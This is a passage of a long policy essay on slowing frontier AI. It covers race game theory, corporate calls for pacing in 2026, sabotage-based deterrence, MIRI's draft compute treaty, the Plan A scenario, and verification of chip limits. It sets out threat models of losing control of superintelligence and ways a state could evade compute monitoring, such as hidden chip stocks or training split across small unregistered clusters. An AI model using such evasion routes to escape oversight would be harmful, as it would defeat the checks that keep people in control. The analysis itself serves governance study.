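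RAND's most ambitious proposal of this kind is called Freedom of Action. Chessen (2026), in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, argues that America could lose options by committing itself either too early or too late. He compares seven strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each relies on assumptions nobody has yet confirmed. Anthropic's Jack Clark sums up the underlying RAND paper in his newsletter. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the choice between the strategies depends on five uncertainties:

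- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits;
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably;
- whether countries can cooperate to restrain development;
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead;
- whether technology controls could stop a rival's programme.

If danger is close, for example, strategies that gain time become more attractive. If countries cannot cooperate, restraint would require coercion. In the meantime, RAND wants the government to pay for safety research, ways to monitor computing power, technology to verify agreements, and emergency plans. In the worked example, these investments would increase *d* or make a disaster less likely, which would make waiting more valuable.

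However, a government cannot keep every option open. Measures that preserve an American lead may convince China to hurry, which would make a moratorium harder to negotiate. A government could also keep investing in its options and never choose one. It can use RAND's five uncertainties to decide what to find out, but it still has to decide how sure it must be before it acts.

### Promises with a trigger

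A conditional commitment specifies in advance both a sign to watch for and the response to it. Bostrom's most elaborate model suggests why this can be better than either an immediate ban or a fixed delay. In the model, developers do not know how dangerous their system is, but they test it repeatedly as they make it safer. Their best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

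The tests in this model are crude, because a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test only 20 per cent of the time. It would pass three in a row about half the time, while a system with a 10 per cent chance would pass all three 73 per cent of the time. Three passes would help rule out a very dangerous system but would barely distinguish between these two.

Conditional commitments can also appeal to people who disagree about the future. Someone who thinks AI will never automate its own research can promise to slow down if it does, and expect never to have to. This is one reason the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends such commitments in its 2026 report on automated AI research. IFP's researchers were responding to the letter from AI companies' employees about an international slowdown.

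One proposal is to set thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences against AI-enabled attacks, or useful applications of existing AI. AI abilities might still improve much faster than they do today. This would reduce the downsides of waiting, because patients and businesses would keep getting new products while the riskiest research slowed down.

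The IFP researchers do not think the evidence yet justifies such a slowdown. For now, they recommend 23 preparatory measures, such as giving the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year. They chose measures that target serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and are worth their cost even if automated research never becomes dangerous. They ruled out measures that would penalise cautious companies and countries or create a regulator that someone could easily misuse. They fear that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis crudely, for example by banning data centres.

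The trigger is the weak point of any such plan. IFP's researchers leave the testing centre to set the thresholds, but one obvious choice, a threshold based on public models, might already have missed an acceleration in AI progress. The researchers cited August data from Epoch AI that showed no recent acceleration, but METR's November study found one inside Anthropic.

A trigger also has to leave time to respond. METR's time horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months, so if a government took six months to act, the horizon would more than triple in that time. The trigger would have to go off well before abilities became dangerous, when the evidence would be weaker and more people would call it a false alarm.

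How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In the worked example, building stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 1 in 11. A group facing those stakes should therefore refuse to build a system that is 85 per cent likely to be safe, because a 15 per cent chance of disaster is too high. Waiting for proof of danger before refusing would be a serious mistake, even though most of the systems rejected on such evidence would have been harmless.

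People who promise to act when a warning sign appears may also no longer want to when it does, as companies that dropped earlier safety pledges have shown. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) raise this problem for states in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Some proposals for a moratorium would halt development once tests detected hazardous abilities such as hacking, but armed forces want these same abilities, so detecting them could give governments a stronger reason to continue.

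IFP's version is especially easy to escape, because crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources. A government could keep that promise by discussing the move without making it. There is a sensible reason for the weaker promise, since an automatic response to a faulty measurement could be very costly.

A stronger commitment would take effect automatically unless a named authority publicly cancelled it. Another design, which the *International AI Safety Report* also describes, would require developers to stop at a certain level of ability until they produced evidence of safety. These designs differ most when the evidence is unclear. An inconclusive test lets development continue if developers have promised to stop when someone shows that a system is dangerous, but it stops them if they must first show that the system is safe.

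## Whether rivals could agree to hold back

A developer that promises to stop when a warning sign appears has to consider what its rivals will do. If they carry on, stopping may only change who builds the most powerful system. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when rivals in this position would hold back rather than race.

### Two games

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 1. A developer that holds back while its rival races gets 0. The outcome then depends on how much a developer gains by racing alone:

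| A developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 3 | 3 | 1 |

If a developer gets 5 from racing alone, racing is better whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and get 1 each, although they could have had 4 each by holding back. Promises do not help, because each developer would gain by breaking its own.

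If the payoff from racing alone is 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, the average payoff is 4*q* from holding back and 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, from racing, so holding back is better if *q* is above 50 per cent. Neither side wants to break an agreement that the other will keep, but either may race because it doesn't trust the other.

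Developers' beliefs about the danger determine which game they are playing. Suppose winning alone is worth 6 if the winner keeps control of its system and nothing if it does not. A developer that sees one chance in six of losing control will value racing alone at 5, and one that sees an even chance will value it at 3. The game changes when that chance reaches one in three, if the other payoffs stay the same. Two companies with identical chips and staff could therefore be in different games if they interpret the same safety tests differently.

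Convincing only one company of the danger is not enough. The company that puts the risk at one in six will race anyway. Its more worried rival, knowing this, gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it races too. If both were certain that any racer would lose control, neither would gain anything by racing, and they would hardly need an agreement.

Rivals who meet repeatedly can also escape the prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish the other's racing by racing in every later round. With these payoffs, that threat is enough to make holding back worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one in four. Companies that release a model every few months are in roughly this position. The threat stops working when one company might win the whole contest in a single round, because its rivals could not punish it after it had won.

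### How much care a racing team takes

Real developers can race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can win by choosing less safety when *μ* is small.

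Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds a risk of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

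*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
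| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race to build AI, more teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely. The researchers were surprised to find that letting teams know each other's capabilities does too. With that knowledge, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a narrow lead means little safety. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 produces a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. An extra team can then reduce the danger if skill matters much more than cutting corners, because a weak team becomes less likely to win.

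The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount, that the first system built decides the whole outcome, and that teams choose their level of safety once, knowing exactly how dangerous each level is. Teams in the model also can't make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams to a safer level. In the rows for full enmity, teams consider coming second as bad as causing a disaster, which is probably rare even among bitter competitors.

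Later models relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager allowed for luck, so the better performer does not always win. They found that knowledge can help or harm, because teams that discover a wide gap between them have no reason to cut corners, while teams that discover a close race have more reason to. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled developers who choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds and copy whatever succeeds. If someone can win soon, those who ignore safety win at society's expense. In a long race, society would gain from more risk-taking under some conditions, so a rule that always demands more caution can be a mistake.

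### What the companies said in 2026

A company in a stag hunt would say it wanted to slow down if the others did, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same and race anyway. The calls for restraint that AI companies and their staff made in 2026 are therefore hard to interpret.

In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,300 AI company employees ask the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Fist and Khan of IFP). They are asking for the means to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

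In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI abilities must grow more slowly. AI's growing part in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

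His plan has three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

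Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about an intelligence explosion, which could happen entirely on unreleased systems. The Brussels Times reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta still wanted to press ahead at full speed.

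Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Anyone who believes that faces a prisoner's dilemma, because racing while rivals hold back looks better than everyone holding back. Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

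OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November, proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The company wants to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

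OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also decided to publish its perplexity scores. The race model suggests that publishing them could be dangerous, because rivals who learn that the race is close may take less care. But that result is about rivals knowing each other's capability. In a stag hunt, knowing that a rival is being careful makes holding back worthwhile, and evaluators inside the companies could report on care while keeping much else secret.

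### What restraint costs a company

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars when Amodei's essay came out, and AI shares fell that week. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

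Eleven days after that listing, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to better protect it from theft and improve its alignment. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

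This is evidence, though not very strong evidence, against the simplest prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody gives up any lead without a promise in return. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The critic also reports that Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors and cost it revenue. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the critic believes that something was delayed.

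Investors did not obviously punish the company. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day the delay became news, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the essay.

Restraint can also bring rewards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract better staff and their rivals copy them to compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a reward of more than 1 for holding back would make it the better choice whatever the rival did. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would have the same effect, which is why Amodei now wants a law. According to Tech Trenches, he wants Congress to make every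 leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next.

Without either, competition tends to weaken promises. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for diplomacy on AI safety, writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution. He adds that they move these thresholds because they fear losing their competitive advantage.

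### Handing the lead to someone worse

The companies usually justify not stopping alone by saying that someone less careful would take over. In June, according to Fortune, Anthropic favoured a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries would "agree to stop under the same conditions". Tech Trenches called this a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, because one of the others would always refuse. But in a stag hunt, a conditional promise is reasonable, and it becomes useful when enough rivals make the same one.

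The argument also depends on how much racing changes everyone's behaviour. Suppose a careful developer, working at its own pace, has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and its rival 30 per cent. If the careful one drops out, the risk is 30 per cent. If it stays, and each has an even chance of winning, the risk averages 20 per cent plus whatever the race adds by making both hurry. Staying in therefore reduces the risk only if the race adds less than 10 percentage points. Amodei hopes that a good example will instead make the rival safer. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that to set this example from the front, Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence, which encourages others to race too.

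Between countries, the argument depends on the size of the American lead. In May, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that an American government analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the best American ones. A six-week delay would use up less than a fifth of that lead. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might not, since copying a leader is often easier than overtaking one, and Miailhe puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at 15 per cent, against about 75 per cent for the United States. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough that worry about China is a fairly weak objection to slowing down.

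Amodei does not want a slowdown to let China overtake. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of models. In the race model, such measures widen the leader's margin, which allows more care, but they may also increase enmity, which leads to less care. The Global Times' reaction suggests that they do increase enmity.

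The main reply is that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system nobody controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* disputes that whoever reaches something like AGI first wins, and predicts "No Winners, Many Losers" in its subtitle. OpenAI reasons similarly when it says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

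This reply is very strong if loss of control is likely, but it does not help a government that mainly fears its rival will keep control and use the system to dominate everyone else. That government would need some guarantee about how the winner would behave, such as an early agreement to share the benefits. It also matters whether people who reject a pause would want one that included everybody. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because AI offers great benefits, he believes people can build it safely, and authoritarian states might build it first. Mowshowitz asks whether he would still object if every relevant country took part. If so, he prefers building AI to universal restraint, and reassurance about China would not change his mind.

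### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that states would keep a moratorium, and in *Superintelligence Strategy* they propose deterrence instead. If one country tried to gain control of the world through superintelligence, others would sabotage the attempt. These rivals might begin by spying and secretly spoiling a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The three call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and argue that large countries are already in this situation.

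This approach is attractive because rivals need not trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a rival that races alone gains nothing, instead of 5, if sabotage succeeds. Sabotage would only have to succeed more than one time in five to bring the expected gain from racing alone below 4, which would turn the game into a stag hunt. Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting countries inspect each other's projects.

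In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under the new proposal, it would have to strike first, against a research project, based on its own judgement that the project had gone too far. If the target country also had nuclear weapons, a mistaken strike could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

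The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A country cannot punish what it does not notice, and it may attack a harmless project by mistake. The acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic supports him, because it was hard to see in the company's released models. Defenders can answer that intelligence agencies see more than the public does, and that even an uncertain threat discourages people. But a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work, spread it over many sites and finish quickly.

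The threat would also do little about competition within one country. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies, are both American, and the US government could slow them both by law but has so far declined to.

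## Whether an agreement could be verified and kept

An American law would not bind a Chinese company such as DeepSeek. To restrain everyone who might build superintelligence, states would need an agreement and a way to check each other's compliance. Negotiators would first have to specify what the agreement forbids.

An agreement to prevent superintelligence would be difficult to verify, because nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define it as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and no inspector could safely test for that. They would prefer to limit what a finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training. An agreement therefore has to limit things that inspectors can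 count or watch, such as chips, the computing power used in training, or certain kinds of research. These are imperfect substitutes for limits on capability. For example, a limit on computing power could block a large, harmless weather-forecasting model but allow a small, dangerous model.

### A treaty to halt development

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Their November 2025 draft shows in detail what the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* could look like.

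The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every state. They would form its Executive Council, which could later admit other members and could act only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. MIRI's researchers want the whole world to join because they think a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

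The main limits apply to training, which the draft measures in arithmetic operations (FLOP):

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ to retrain an existing one.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
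- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, took about three times as many operations as the limit allows, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed it. People could keep using those models but not retrain them heavily. The technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

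Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these chips and would update the register every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any, and even a broken chip would count until inspectors had overseen its destruction. Smaller groups could stay where they were, because 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and almost two years to perform 10²⁴.

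The draft also bans research that advances the most capable AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI's researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them, reward whistleblowers and gather intelligence. If a country cheated or refused to join, the coalition would start with export controls and sanctions, and its members could then disrupt the country's AI projects by other means.

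Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and cost industry and investors a great deal. They also admit that governments are not yet willing to sign it. They accept the drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable.

The draft controls the training of new AI systems much more tightly than the use of existing ones. It warns that once a trained system can substantially automate AI research, an agreement must also control how people run it, and that these controls would be more intrusive. METR has since found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress, so a treaty signed now might need some of these controls from the start.

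### How a fixed limit wears away

The limit of 10²⁴ operations would not mean the same thing for long, because researchers keep finding ways to get a given ability from less computing. MIRI's researchers put the historical saving at a factor of three a year. Chan and colleagues assume that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which comes to a factor of about six. If a system takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and the requirement falls threefold each year, the time *t* until it takes only 10²⁴ is given by

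3ᵗ = 100, so *t* = log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

With a sixfold saving, it takes about 2.6 years. The same arithmetic applies to the number of chips that can escape registration:

| Years from now | Operations needed, if they fall 3-fold a year | Operations needed, if they fall 6-fold a year | H100s that match 16 today (3-fold) | H100s that match 16 today (6-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 16 | 16 |
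| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² | 0.2 | 0.01 |

A fixed limit would therefore forbid a system today, but within five years at the slower rate of progress, or three at the faster rate, anyone with permission to train models could build its equal without exceeding the limit. To keep the limit equally strict, the coalition would have to cut it each year to a third or a sixth of its previous level, and reduce the maximum size of unregistered clusters just as fast. After three years at the slower rate, one H100 could do more than 16 can now. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which MIRI's researchers consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

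The draft's voting rules make this worse. The director-general of the technical body can tighten a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both America and China approve it. If either country withholds approval, the old limit returns, while the systems it permits become more capable.

MIRI's answer is the ban on research. If the ban reduced the saving to a factor of 1.5 a year, the hundredfold fall would take more than 11 years. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a roughly sevenfold saving by itself, and another such idea could arrive without warning. New hardware could have a similar effect. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog predicted, without giving a source, that analogue chips might run today's best models on about 20 watts by the mid-2030s. Chips that efficient would defeat any plan that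 relies on finding large data centres.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, proposed slowing AI without halting it. Its proposal, *AI 2040* (known as Plan A), is a scenario in which America and China make a deal shortly before AI can fully automate AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Scott Alexander describes the plan's first steps in *Introducing Plan A*, though he is not an independent judge because he contributed some of the writing. The two countries would take joint control of new chips by putting auditors into the few companies that make them. They would trace existing chips through customer records and, by the plan's estimate, find 98.5 per cent. All these chips would go to licensed data centres that both sides could inspect. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Daniel Kokotajlo,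 who co-wrote the plan, does not expect it to be expensive. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

Under the proposal Kokotajlo described in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, data centres that serve customers would stay private, but slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. Research data centres would publish everything they did, so that rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists could all look for violations. He prefers this to monthly visits from auditors, which would leave a developer free to do as it liked between visits.

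Plan A lets the number of chips keep growing while it holds back new algorithms. Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher, objects that this piles up "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed after computing power had grown a hundredfold, developers would resume the race with all of that power. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes research about three times as fast, so a hundred times would make it about ten times as fast. A leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year without the deal might then take just over a month.

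The plan therefore makes the new chips easy to destroy. Each chip would stop working unless the rival country kept sending it a code. America would also build its new data centres somewhere like Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. Either country could then seize the other's chips without attacking its home territory. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, doubted that Canadians would agree to this. He answered that other countries would volunteer in return for money or influence. She also pointed out that a country that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own. Kokotajlo expects that loss to grow over time, so the threat to destroy a rival's chips might become less believable as more chips were built.

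*Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of unsolved problems, suggests limiting computing power instead of algorithms. This would be easier to enforce and would leave less computing power to fuel rapid AI progress if the agreement collapsed. But letting algorithms improve would give more help to hidden projects, because better algorithms spread to them in a way that chips do not.

The plan puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply only a 4 to 17 per cent chance that countries adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. He compares following the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but thinks every alternative is worse.

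The timing has become harder to defend since July. In the scenario, the deal starts about a year before AI can do all of a company's coding, and hidden projects become much more worrying if the deal starts later. The group's own November forecast puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which leaves little of the year the plan needs. The monitoring technology alone would take at least that long.

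Kokotajlo already had another regret, that nothing important happens in the scenario until China agrees to a deal. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first. One tentative idea is to make them use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training, which he guesses now take about half. Officials could check this without Chinese inspectors or much knowledge of AI, and he thinks it might slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. MIRI's researchers likewise suggest starting with openness between countries and adding limits in stages.

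### Chips that nobody declares

Inspectors at a declared data centre can count the chips and see what they are doing. Finding undeclared data centres is harder, and official paperwork is not enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, and found that satellite pictures of both contradicted some of what the companies had announced.

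Outside estimates are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *Data centers* uses satellite images and permits to estimate the computing power of large sites. Its *AI data centers updates* reports that in November the group cut its estimate for Huawei's Horinger site from the equivalent of 89,000 H100s to 81,000. This 9 per cent correction is much larger than the 1.5 per cent that Plan A expects to miss. Inspectors on the ground would be much more accurate, but only at sites they knew about.

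A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the plan's estimate that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power if it started a year before the deal. The median is equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips, before allowing for detection. At the Horinger site's rate of power use, these would need about 3,000 megawatts, as much as three large nuclear reactors produce. More efficient chips would need less power, and the plan describes a hypothetical smaller project hidden beneath a hydroelectric station.

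A hidden stock of that size would be far more dangerous to MIRI's treaty than to Plan A. At full speed, 1.5 million H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 11 minutes. Under the treaty's worldwide halt, a cheat with these chips would soon have the most capable AI. Under Plan A, it would have to overtake declared projects that had about a hundred times its computing power. Plan A estimates that this would take more than a decade and that a hidden project would have less than a 10 per cent chance of success.

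That ten-year estimate depends heavily on Kokotajlo's guess that a project with a hundredth of the chips would do research ten times more slowly. At that rate, a leap that takes the declared projects one year would take the hidden one ten. If each tenfold cut in chips only halved the speed, the hidden project would need four years. Kokotajlo replies that anyone who fears what a small project could do should fear the present race even more, since today's companies have far more chips. This is a good reason to want some restraint, but it doesn't make a hidden project easier to find.

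The low odds might not deter China anyway. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would benefit just from America slowing down, so China could sign the deal, keep a secret project and gain even if the project failed. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese companies copy so much from American ones that slowing America would slow China too. If so, China would gain less from cheating, though perhaps still enough to make it worthwhile.

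Chips already sold pose the same problem. Scher and colleagues argue that tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though these will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of chips outside the system, whatever their share of the total. They reject voluntary registration because each country would assume the other was holding chips back. They also think software that reports on chips remotely is too immature to replace physical inspection.

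Another way to cheat is to split a training run among many small sites. A set of 16 H100s doesn't have to be registered, and a hundred sets, costing about $50 million, could together perform 10²⁴ operations in a week if they lost no time communicating. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are. It also limits the memory of an unregistered set and requires countries to watch for unusual sales. Ordinary internet connections would greatly slow the run, but a government could afford many more than a hundred sets and wait longer than a week.

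### Publish research or ban it

MIRI's draft bans research that produces dangerous ideas. Plan A instead slows the discovery of better algorithms and publishes all the research that continues, so that everyone can judge whether it is safe.

In the debate below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that publication would speed up the discovery of an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic noted that the transformer spread because Google researchers published it, and that America has long restricted what experts may publish about radar and nuclear weapons. The critic wanted to limit access to advanced AI research to people with security clearance, and to have China and the United States station officials in each other's laboratories.

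A member of the project replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another participant asked what would happen once both governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, since each could run it in secret without breaking any limit on large data centres. The critic admitted that this would still be very bad and that secrecy would mainly delay the problem.

The disagreement depends partly on whether a small group could find such an algorithm. Another participant in the debate estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. If that is right, limiting chips would also slow the search for better algorithms, and governments would have less reason to police what scientists say. But the participant gave no evidence for the estimate in the discussion, and a single discovery from the other 10 per cent could be enough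 to get around the limits.

A ban also requires someone to decide which research it covers. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and want to exempt narrow applications. But a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one, and an inspector would often have to guess which use the researcher intended.

### Who controls the enforcers

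A body able to stop superintelligence would itself be very powerful. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog called Plan A an "unprecedented intrusion" of government into the economy. The reader found the idea of Washington and Beijing monitoring all computing in real time at least as frightening as superintelligence. The plan requires less monitoring than that, since it leaves laptops alone and keeps customers' conversations private. But the two governments would still control almost all of the world's supply of a very valuable resource.

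Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative concentrates power far more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. To guard against abuse of the agreement, they propose narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries. This reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting the inspectors long before the danger might arise.

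The vetoes in MIRI's draft protect America and China from each other but protect nobody else. India or Brazil would have to obey limits that it could not block, and the Council's members would also fund the coalition. Plan A treats other countries similarly, and Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The plan does offer them data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, and each country would regulate its own companies. Kokotajlo expects published research to expose a regulator that bullied one company or favoured another, but that would help only where courts or voters could act on it.

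### What people would give up, and for how long

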